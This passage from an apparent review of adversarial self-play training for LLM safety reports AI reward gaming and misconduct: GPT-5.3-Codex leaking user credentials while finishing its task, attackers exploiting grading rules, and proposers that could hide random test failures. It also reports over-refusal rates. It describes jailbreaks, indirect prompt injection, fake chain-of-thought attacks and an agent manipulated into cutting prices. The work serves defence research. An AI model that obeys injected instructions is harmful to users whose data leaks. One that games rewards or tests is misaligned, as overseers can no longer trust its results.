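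In this argument, the KL penalty breaks ties between equally good replies and stops the attacker from dropping any prompt that its reference model could write. The defender therefore has to reply well to all of those prompts.

The penalty also means that harmful replies never disappear completely. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful reply to some disguised request 70% of the time, and the judge prefers the safe reply in 62% of comparisons. In the model of preferences behind DPO, that is a reward gap of 0.5. With β at 0.1, the odds of a harmful reply fall by a factor of e^5, or about 148, so the equilibrium defender still replies harmfully 1.5% of the time. If the judge preferred the safe reply in 73% of comparisons, the rate would be about 0.01%.

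The argument also assumes that the defender can set its reply to each prompt independently and knows which seed the prompt came from. The real defender sees only the prompt, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose the attacker can turn both a harmful and a harmless seed into the same ambiguous request. If most copies of this request come from harmful seeds, the defender should deflect it. The attacker then does better by using the request for harmless seeds, because it is rewarded when the defender deflects those. Once most copies come from harmless seeds, the defender should answer, and the attacker does better by switching back. The defender's best reply therefore depends on the attacker's behavior, and the incentives are circular, as in the disguise game. The game may still have only one equilibrium, but the paper's argument does not prove it.

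The equilibrium's uniqueness also does not show that training reaches it. In the idealised game, the defender's best policy is the same whatever the attacker does, so the defender would gain nothing from training against an adaptive attacker. A real defender may benefit because it has limited weights and learns mainly from the prompts it sees in training, but experiments are needed to show how much.

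### Safety, usefulness and over-refusal

Paulus and colleagues trained defenders from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using plain requests from WildJailbreak as seeds. The ordinary Llama model refused to write attacks, so the Llama attacker started from an "abliterated" version, with its refusal behaviour removed. Each run could use 16 H200 GPUs for up to 48 hours, far more compute than Self-RedTeam needs.

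The figures below are percentages. The first four rows give attack success on disguised requests, and the last three measure knowledge, instruction following and answers to difficult user questions.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, untrained | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
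| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| IFBench | 29.4 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
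| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

For Qwen, AdvGame greatly reduces attack success with few drawbacks. For Llama, the defender stays useful on ordinary tasks but refuses three in ten harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. It does not refuse more on XSTest, whose harmless requests contain alarming words instead of a jailbreak's structure. Paulus and colleagues blame the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to write many convincing harmless-but-suspicious prompts. *Learning to Attack and Defend* gives this explanation some support, since it found that models without refusal behaviour make poor attackers until they train for the role. Nobody has tested the explanation by training the Llama defender against a stronger attacker.

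The Llama defender also remains weak against DAN's role-playing prompts. Latent adversarial training, an existing defence that perturbs a model's internal activations instead of training an attacker alongside it, had a 0% attack success rate on DAN and about the same rate as AdvGame on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. Its model answered only 62% of the harmless XSTest requests and scored 20.7% on Arena-Hard, although it started from the older Llama-3-8B.

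The researchers also ran adaptive attacks on the trained defenders. TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of revision at once, and GCG uses the defender's gradients to find a string, often unreadable, that triggers a harmful reply. AdvGame's own attacker had ten attempts at each request.

| Attack | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, untrained | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
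|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% | 34.4% | 15.9% | 9.7% |

AdvGame's advantage is large against the two attacks that produce readable prompts and disappears against GCG. This fits its training, in which a KL penalty keeps the attacker close to ordinary language. Nobody tested the finished defenders by training a new attacker against them, a test that researchers did run in Go.

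### How much a learning attacker adds

In experiments on Qwen, Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time. The fixed attacker in one run had learned only the output format and was never trained to attack successfully.

| Version | HarmBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3% |
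| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8% |
| Separate scores instead of comparisons | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3% |
| No averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6% |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5% |

Of the changes tested, keeping the attacker fixed hurts results the least. Compared with the untrained model, the fixed-attacker run achieves 99% of full AdvGame's reduction in attack success on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Most of the robustness on these benchmarks therefore comes from training the defender on rewritten requests with a good judge and stable updates. Self-RedTeam's ablation didn't include this comparison, but AdvGame's result makes it more likely that much of Self-RedTeam's gain also came from practice with disguised requests.

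A learning attacker may still matter for the attacks that remain, since WildJailbreak attacks succeed about half as often when the defender trains against one. But each row appears to describe a single run. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trained the same Qwen defender by a different method, and three repeats of one recipe had standard deviations of 5.4 points on WildJailbreak and 5.8 on DAN. If AdvGame's results vary as much, its differences of 8.1 and 4.7 points could be chance. The ablation also uses fixed sets of attacks, and co-training might help more against adaptive ones.

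Replacing comparisons with separate scores raised both players' validation rewards but made the defender less safe. Collusion would produce the same pattern, but the rewards from the two runs are not comparable because each run used its own judge to calculate them. Paulus and colleagues suspect that separate scores are easier to exploit than comparisons, and that a judge with 7 billion parameters, which also gave higher rewards, is easier to exploit than one with 32 billion.

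The ablation does not test either of the changes that motivated AdvGame. The closest thing to a test is comparing the GRPO version with Self-RedTeam, which it resembles apart from its separate models and rewards that are not opposites. Attacks succeed against the GRPO version slightly less often than against Self-RedTeam on HarmBench (14.9% versus 16.8%) and much less often on WildJailbreak (22.3% versus 41.1%). The two changes may therefore help, though the methods also differ in their judges and computing budgets. On HarmBench, most of AdvGame's lead comes from the preference-based training.

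### MAGIC: separate models with nearly opposite rewards

MAGIC, also from ICML 2026, uses separate models but keeps the rewards almost opposite. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward, plus a bonus for correct formatting. Each model trains for 15 steps while the other stays frozen. Because untrained models often refused to write attacks, the attacker first learned by imitation from 8,800 rewritten harmful requests in 20 styles, including role play, appeals to authority and Morse code. It later combined styles, for example by adding a persona and then translating the request into French.

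*MAGIC* also strengthens Self-RedTeam's safety theorem by treating the game as sequential and requiring the defender to reply optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would not send. At such an equilibrium, the defender never gives an unsafe reply, whereas Self-RedTeam's theorem guarantees only that its replies are safe on average. A KL penalty would undermine this guarantee by leaving harmful replies some probability, and MAGIC trains without one. Like the other theorems, this one does not show that training reaches such an equilibrium.

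For Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell from 36.5% to 2.3% on disguised WildGuardTest requests and from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak. The model still answered 96.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. Opposite rewards therefore do not prevent large gains on benchmarks. But Qwen3Guard both supplied the training rewards and scored these tests. On plain HarmBench requests, attack success fell from 25.0% to 1.9% when scored by Qwen3Guard, but only from 25.6% to 13.4% when scored by GPT-4o. The defender seems to have learned partly to satisfy its judge, although the drop measured by GPT-4o still shows a real improvement.

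GPT-4o also judged the adaptive attacks. PAIR's success rate fell from 44.4% to 25.3%, and TAP's fell from 63.8% to 35.6%. AutoDAN-turbo, which builds a library of attack strategies, still succeeded 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0%.

*MAGIC* also includes a run with a frozen attacker, in this case one that had completed the imitation stage.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak attack success | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
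|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

Here, letting the attacker learn instead of keeping it frozen made the defender less resistant to WildJailbreak attacks but much less likely to refuse harmless requests. The defender trained without any attacker resisted as many attacks as the one trained with a frozen attacker, but it did so by refusing too much, including half of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. Judged by attack success alone, the defender trained with a learning attacker would rank last of the three.

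The trained attacker was effective against models it had not trained with. Its rewrites of 600 harmful requests succeeded against Mistral-7B 64.2% of the time, compared with 46.8% for an untrained attacker. Against its own training partner, it succeeded 9.0% of the time, slightly less than the untrained attacker's 10.5%. The defender had adapted to its partner's style and learned to resist simpler rewrites.

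### Giving the attacker a head start

In June 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a GRPO method, AdvGRPO, in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. They found that when both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts. In a simplified game where each attack either succeeds or fails and the success rate is 2%, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability 0.98^8, or about 85%. They then all receive the same reward, so the attacker learns nothing from that group.

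Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore first trained only the attacker, against a frozen GPT-4.1. A 7-billion-parameter attacker's success rate on HarmBench rose from 29.0% to 69.5%. They then co-trained the attacker with a Qwen2.5-7B defender, alternating between the two models every ten steps.

Their rewards handle gibberish differently from AdvGame's. The judge scores each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 10 for relevance (a), harmful content (c) and detail (d). The attack reward is A = a(c + d)/200. The attacker receives A, plus a reward for the quality of its own prompt, and the defender receives 1 − A. Gibberish is irrelevant, so A is 0 and the attacker gains nothing by provoking it. A careful definition of success can therefore remove the attacker's incentive even when this part of the game has a constant sum. But the defender earns full reward for gibberish. To prevent one form of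 this, the researchers give the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin. Under AdvGame's swapped rewards, neither the attacker nor the defender gains from gibberish.

| Qwen2.5-7B defender | HarmBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% |
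| Co-trained with a 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| Co-trained with a 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% |

The larger attacker produced a safer defender that also refused more harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare these results with figures copied from the AdvGame paper, but the two papers' measurements of the same untrained model differ too much for the comparison to be reliable. For example, the untrained model answers 95.6% of harmless XSTest requests in one paper and 82.4% in the other. AdvGRPO's apparent lead over AdvGame on XSTest, 95.6% to 81.2%, therefore comes almost entirely from the difference in measurement.

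Over three repeats, removing the attacker's head start raised average attack success from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench and from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak. Without the head start, the WildJailbreak results had a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Even with the head start, GRPO attackers almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for less predictable wording produced a few more settings, such as documentaries and training courses, but cut attack success from 83.9% to 73.4%. These attackers had trained against a frozen GPT-4.1, and Self-RedTeam's attacks were more varied when the defender also learned, so the attacks may be less repetitive in co-training. Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the narrow range of attacks explains their defender's weakness on DAN, and they suggest training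 the attacker against a varied pool of defenders.

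## GPT-Red: one attacker trained against many defenders at OpenAI

OpenAI has tried the varied pool of defenders that Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest, on a much larger scale. Its July 2026 paper, *GPT-Red*, describes an attacker trained against many defenders at once. Training the attacker took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, and the paper calls it the largest safety training run yet published. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier OpenAI project that used reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser agent.

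### Prompt injection

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which usually means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message might tell the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address. The agent receives the request and the email as one sequence of text, so it has to work out which instructions to follow. OpenAI trains its models to apply an instruction hierarchy in which system messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages, and text from tools such as a mail program.

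The instruction in the email is an indirect injection because it reaches the agent through text the user didn't write. In a direct injection, the user writes the instruction, hoping to override a rule in a higher-ranking message, such as an order never to reveal a PIN. A jailbreak asks for something harmful in itself, but an injection may ask for something as ordinary as sending a message, so an agent can't resist injections just by refusing requests that sound dangerous. It also can't refuse everything, because then it would never write the user's summary.

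### The training loop

Each round has seven steps:

1. The training program picks an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from the population.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, such as the body of one email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the agent send out a secret key.
3. The attacker drafts attacks and tries them on the defender. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one attack, and the program discards the trial runs.
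4. The program checks whether the attack is valid, using both fixed rules and language models. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The program inserts the attack at the chosen place, and the defender resumes its work from there.
6. The attacker earns reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns reward if it resisted the attack and completed the user's task.
7. The program updates both models by reinforcement learning.

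### What each rule prevents

GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a few ordinary files, and never the file that holds the agent's standing instructions. In direct injections, it writes a single low-ranking message. If it could edit anything, it could succeed without finding a weakness, by rewriting the user's request. The program also sets the goal, so GPT-Red can't earn reward by asking for something harmless that the agent would have done anyway.

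The validity checks restrict what the attack may contain. An attack may have to match the format of the tool's normal output or stay under a length limit. If the attacker replaces a document with an image, the image must keep the facts the user's task requires. GPT-Red also trained on some jailbreaks, which must pass two more filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to translate or reformat it, since the reply would add nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation.

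A reward of 0 for invalid attacks deters cheating only if a valid attack that fails earns at least 0. If a failed attack earned −1, as in the simplified Self-RedTeam example, an attacker that was likely to fail would score higher by submitting something invalid.

The defender runs again after the attacker submits, so an attack that worked once by luck may fail in the run that counts. This favours attacks that work reliably.

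These rules do not correct errors in grading. Some of OpenAI's attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules. In one example, the defender had to avoid symbols and emoji, so the attacker asked for a reply in a language whose characters the grading program counted as symbols. The attacker earned reward for this, though few people would call the reply a security failure.

### Can both sides be rewarded at once?

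If every reward is 0 or 1, an indirect injection has three possible results once the attack passes the checks:

| Result | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Defender obeys the injection | 1 | 0 |
| Defender ignores it and completes the user's task | 0 | 1 |
| Defender ignores it but fails at the user's task | 0 | 0 |

The sum of the two players' rewards varies, but only because the defender earns nothing when it fails at the task. No result rewards both players, so they have nothing to gain by colluding. The attacker also gains nothing by merely confusing the defender. Paulus and colleagues gave up opposite rewards in AdvGame because those rewards let the attacker gain that way.

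The defender's reward must depend on resisting the attack as well as on finishing the task. If it depended only on the task, both players could earn full reward when the agent finished the task and also leaked the key. GPT-5.3-Codex did this in one of the paper's examples, where it uploaded the user's credentials and then correctly answered the user's question about a company's accounts.

### Testing drafts before submitting

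After each trial, GPT-Red may see the defender's full run, the probabilities of the defender's tokens and feedback from judge models. It can also write programs that test many variants at once. In one run, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

OpenAI measured the value of these trials by comparing two versions of an attacker that had no special training. One made independent attempts, while the other used the same number of queries in sequence and could learn from each result. The sequential attacker succeeded on more problems, and its lead generally grew with the number of queries.

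Trials also help a weak attacker start learning. If each draft independently has a 2% chance of working, an attacker that tries 50 drafts has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works, which it can then submit. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead gave their attacker a head start to get it learning.

### The controlled runs

OpenAI studied self-play on a smaller scale using direct injections. The defender, a small GPT-5 model, had to obey a rule in a high-ranking message while the attacker wrote a lower-ranking message. The attacker started from an internal model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. This avoided the problem Self-RedTeam had with Llama-based attackers refusing.

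The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and then dipped as the defender learned to resist the attacker's latest method. Early attacks claimed to replace the system's instructions. Later ones included fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's text as its own conclusions.

Defenders trained through self-play improved faster and became more robust than those trained against either of two frozen attackers, one of which could test its drafts. The evaluation used direct injections that the defenders had not seen in training.

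But neither frozen attacker had learned to attack through reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows only that a trained attacker is more useful than a prompted one, not whether the attacker must keep learning alongside the defender. A fairer comparison would be to train a new defender against an attacker frozen at the end of self-play. Most of the test attacks also came from attackers that OpenAI had trained, which may have favoured defenders trained against similar ones.

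OpenAI then paired attackers and defenders saved at different points in one training run. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones, whichever defender they faced. If training had gone in a loop, as it does in the disguise game, some late attackers should have lost the ability to beat early defenders. The result is good evidence against such a loop, though it comes from a single task.

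Attackers that trained alone against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender and worse at beating others. They were also more likely to suffer mode collapse. The paper gives no figures for this experiment, but Self-RedTeam's attacker-only run had the same problem.

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, attackers in self-play with a single defender often suffered mode collapse, settling on a narrow class of attacks even though the defender was also learning. Self-RedTeam's results were better, though its attacks also covered only a few tactics. A single defender has one set of weaknesses at any time, and the attacker can earn reward by exploiting only the easiest.

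### Nine frozen defenders

To see whether a population of defenders would help, OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen models. It then took the attacks that had worked against each model and tried them on the other eight, where many worked less well.

The imperfect transfer suggests that GPT-Red used its trial queries to find each defender's vulnerabilities, since a single universal method would have produced attacks that worked on all nine. In the population methods of game theory, such as policy-space response oracles, an attacker commits to a strategy before it observes which opponent it has drawn. GPT-Red can examine its opponent first, so it benefits more from learning several methods.

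Some of the drop in success is a statistical effect. The researchers selected attacks that had succeeded, some of them by luck, so the success rate would probably have fallen on a second try even against the same model. The experiment measures how attacks vary across defenders, but an attacker could still use a single method against each one. The evidence that GPT-Red varies its attacks within one environment comes from the researchers' reading of examples. Because the nine models were frozen, the result is evidence for training against a population, whether or not that population is learning.

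If attacks found on one model often fail on another, testing a new model by replaying old attacks will make it look more robust than it is.

### How GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red

For the full-scale run, GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5. It trained against OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5, on tasks involving web browsing, email, calendars, coding and computer use.

According to OpenAI's post on *GPT-Red*, the company used the attacker to generate injections for GPT-5.6 after the attacker's own training had finished, so GPT-5.6 was not one of its self-play partners. GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks, but OpenAI did not update GPT-Red as GPT-5.6 improved. This stage is therefore adversarial training against a finished attacker, not co-training. Unlike Self-RedTeam, it also keeps the attacker's weights out of the released model, so users do not get a model with GPT-Red's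 skills.

Over several generations, however, the process resembles alternating training. OpenAI used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the post. Each new attacker learns to beat the existing models, and the next model learns to resist that attacker.

### How strong GPT-Red is

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in a replica of a public contest where people had tried prompt injections on AI agents. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. The contest's scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could query the defender, so part of GPT-Red's lead comes from testing its drafts on the defender.

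GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of attack that it had kept out of the model's training.

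| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections in held-out attacks, datasets and domains | The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each domain, and all agentic coding | Resisted just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
| Replica of the public contest | The scenarios and goals | Less than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded |
| Human-written attacks from the contest | The attacks | Resisted all, after correction of one grading error |
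| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | The particular attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first test is harder than a random split because OpenAI ranked the attacks by their success against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Leaving all agentic coding out of training tests whether resistance learned in other settings carries over to an unfamiliar kind of work. Some resistance clearly does, but nearly half the attacks still succeeded on at least one of these tests. Some of the failures come from labeling and grading errors, which OpenAI says prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

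TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the most capable, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest. Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

In an August 2026 addition to the model's system card, OpenAI defines these percentages as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the defender. The earlier 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found at least one attack that worked, so the figures don't show that attack success fell from 84% to 4%. If every query had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker with 20 queries would succeed at least once 54% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier than others and the attacker learns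 from its failures, so the actual figure could be higher or lower. A success rate for each scenario after a fixed number of queries would be more informative for anyone deploying an agent.

### Where robustness did not improve

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) provisionally reports that Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on an internal test of multi-turn jailbreaks. GPT-Red had received less training on jailbreaks than on injections, and OpenAI used it mainly to make GPT-5.6 resist injections. The gains therefore seem to depend on the kind of attack used in training and not to reflect a general resistance to manipulation.

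The ranking of the three models also changes with the test. Attacks succeed least often against Luna in the contest replica, but Luna resists the smallest share of OpenAI's older set of injections through search and function calls, at 89.7% compared with 91.0% for Sol and 94.6% for Terra.

### Problems with the evidence

OpenAI developed GPT-Red, trained GPT-5.6 and ran the tests, and it has a commercial interest in reporting good results. The design of the tests would also raise questions no matter who had run them. TechRepublic points out that independent testing is still needed to find out whether the results hold in other applications.

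The published results can't establish how much of GPT-5.6's robustness came from GPT-Red, because no version of the model was trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The comparison with GPT-5.1 spans several generations of models, which also differ in capability and in other safety training. Still, the controlled runs suggest that trained attackers help, and the improvement on fake chain-of-thought attacks is too large to dismiss.

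A model can also appear robust because it ignores instructions it should follow. An agent needs to act on some of what it reads, such as a note in a code repository that explains how to run the tests. OpenAI claims in its post that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities did not suffer and that its over-refusal tests support this, but the paper gives no over-refusal figures. Researchers should measure how often the trained model ignores such legitimate guidance.

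The biggest problem is that GPT-Red generated much of both the training data and the test data. Even when a test scenario was new to GPT-5.6, it had already trained against GPT-Red's usual attack patterns. OpenAI's own attackers also generated the attacks in five of the paper's six direct-injection benchmarks.

The human-written attacks avoid this problem, but contestants wrote them against earlier models and had no chance to examine GPT-5.6 and change their approach. A perfect score on these attacks is weaker evidence than it appears.

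### When attackers adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed that adapting an attack to a defence can make it far more successful. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose an attack method, adapted it and ran it with ample computing power. Their methods included reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model suggested changes to the attacks, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

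Several of these defences had trained models on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark of agent tasks, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded every time.

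One of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel, was trained with a minimax objective, meaning against the attacks that are worst for it. It instructs a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats failure as a sign of injection. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker that got past this check and made the protected model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Data Sentinel's adversarial training had not made it robust to this new attacker.

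A defence that survives one automated attacker may still fail against people. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants as a group succeeded in every case.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust when the training program optimised new attacks against the model as it learned, though only against the kinds of attack used in training. Nasr also worked on GPT-Red, whose self-play follows this principle. GPT-5.6's training follows it only partly, because GPT-Red had finished learning before it generated GPT-5.6's training attacks.

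The 90% figure should not be applied to GPT-5.6, because most of the 12 defences were much smaller efforts, and Nasr and colleagues warn that their results are not necessarily comparable even with one another. Their paper is more useful for learning how to test a defence than for estimating how often a particular model will fail.

### Outside tests of GPT-5.6 and its successor

Outside tests of GPT-5.6's robustness mostly concern jailbreaks. In every round of testing before launch, the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cyber requests, according to a summary of the system card by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. These results show that outside attackers could find failures in a model OpenAI had tested extensively, but they do not measure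 the model's resistance to prompt injection.

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence, which again mainly concerns jailbreaks, includes internal and external testing and new rounds with OpenAI's latest automated attackers.

### Training a new attacker against the finished model

A stronger test would freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker to beat it. GPT-Red can adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6 within a session, but its weights were trained against older models. A new attacker would receive reward whenever GPT-5.6 failed, so it could learn methods that would have been useless against GPT-5.5. In the Go experiments, this kind of training found weaknesses in programs that had learned to beat their previous adversaries.

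OpenAI's results suggest that a new attacker would do better against GPT-5.6 than the current GPT-Red does. Attackers trained against a single fixed defender specialized in beating it and did worse against others. Although this makes them less useful for generating varied training data, it helps in finding out how badly one model can fail. Later attackers also beat earlier defenders more often, so the next version of GPT-Red would probably beat GPT-5.6 more often too.

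The new attacker should ideally start from a model not closely related to GPT-5.5, because related models may overlook the same attacks. Researchers would need to keep the validity checks, have people confirm a sample of the successful attacks and report how much compute the attacker used. They could also let the attacker plant text in several places, since a real adversary might control more than the single insertion point that OpenAI's tests allow.

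As in Go, a low success rate would be less conclusive than a high one. It would still be more persuasive than a low rate for GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 had trained to resist GPT-Red's attacks.

Neither result directly measures the risk to users. OpenAI tested the model without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-Red could sometimes see token probabilities that a real attacker could not. But a real attacker can keep trying for months after a model's release and can share any method that works.

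## Proposer and solver models that succeed together without learning

GPT-Red and the systems before it train models to resist attacks. Developers also use self-play to teach models mathematics, programming and web search, mainly because good training tasks are scarce. A proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. A verifier, such as a program that runs code, checks the answers, and the proposer and solver both learn from the results. Usually one model plays both roles under different instructions, as in Self-RedTeam.

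The proposer should produce tasks that the solver learns from, but measuring that learning takes a lot of compute. Most systems instead reward the proposer according to the solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The solver learns nothing from a GRPO update on a task it always or never solves, so the proposer gets the highest reward for tasks that are hard but solvable. But the solver can also learn nothing from a task with an ideal solve rate. For example, if a test passes at random a quarter of the time, the solver will succeed on a quarter of its attempts however much it practises.

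### Where the two rewards overlap

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SSR, a system in which a 32-billion-parameter model creates and repairs bugs in real code repositories. As proposer, the model chooses a set of tests, breaks the code and weakens the tests so they miss the bug. As solver, it is given the broken code and the test requirements the proposer removed, and must make all the original tests pass. It typically gets eight attempts, each earning 1 for success or −1 for failure.

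The proposer receives a reward of −1 if its bug fails automatic checks, and −0.8 if all or none of the solver's attempts fix the bug. Otherwise it receives 1 − 1.8s, where s is the fraction of attempts that fix the bug.

| Successful attempts | Proposer's reward | Solver's average reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | −0.8 | −1 | −1.8 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.775 | −0.75 | 0.025 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
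| 7 of 8 | −0.575 | 0.75 | 0.175 |
| 8 of 8 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

As long as at least one attempt succeeds, the proposer's and solver's rewards are almost opposites. Their sum drops sharply when every attempt fails, so both roles gain by avoiding impossible bugs, as the designers intended. But neither reward depends on what the solver learns from a repair, so the proposer is rewarded for controlling the solve rate even if the solver learns nothing.

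### The most profitable solve rate

The table suggests that the proposer should aim for the lowest solve rate above zero. It can't do this reliably, because it controls only the difficulty of the bug and not the result of each attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)^8. The proposer's expected reward is then

R(p) = 1 − 1.8[p + (1 − p)^8]

This curve has a single peak at p ≈ 0.26, where (1 − p)^7 = 1/8 and the proposer's average reward is about 0.37. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues give the target as about 0.2, based on a graph of the same function. More attempts per bug would lower the target, to about 0.06 with 64 attempts, because rare successes would be more likely to show up.

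### How a proposer could hold the solver there

The appendix argues that a capable enough proposer could keep the solver near this target forever. If the proposer can write the tests, it can add one that passes at random with probability p. The solver cannot improve its chances, so the proposer has what game theorists call a dominant strategy, which earns it the best average reward whatever the solver does.

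A designer could require each test to give the same result every time. The proposer could then make the result depend on a hash, a number computed from the text of the solver's code, so that each different repair would pass or fail effectively at random. This version is weaker than the appendix suggests, because a solver that can run the test could keep adding harmless comments until its code passed, which would take about four tries on average.

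If the designer keeps the tests fixed, the proposer could put the random failure in the code and scramble the whole codebase so that the solver cannot find it. According to a footnote, this strategy is not strictly dominant, because the solver could make the code worse, though it would have no reason to. In SSR, the test files must come from the original repository, but the proposer writes the script that runs them and the program that reads the results, so it could hide a random failure in either one.

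The appendix also describes a "tunnel-vision" proposer, which needs much less freedom. It finds one kind of task with an adjustable difficulty, such as long multiplication, and lengthens the numbers as the solver improves. It can also chain tasks together and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver succeeds on each task 70% of the time, it solves a chain of four 24% of the time. To keep the solve rate near that level, the proposer needs a chain of six when practice raises the success rate per task to 80%, and a chain of thirteen at 90%. Both methods keep the solve rate near the target while the solver practises one narrow skill.

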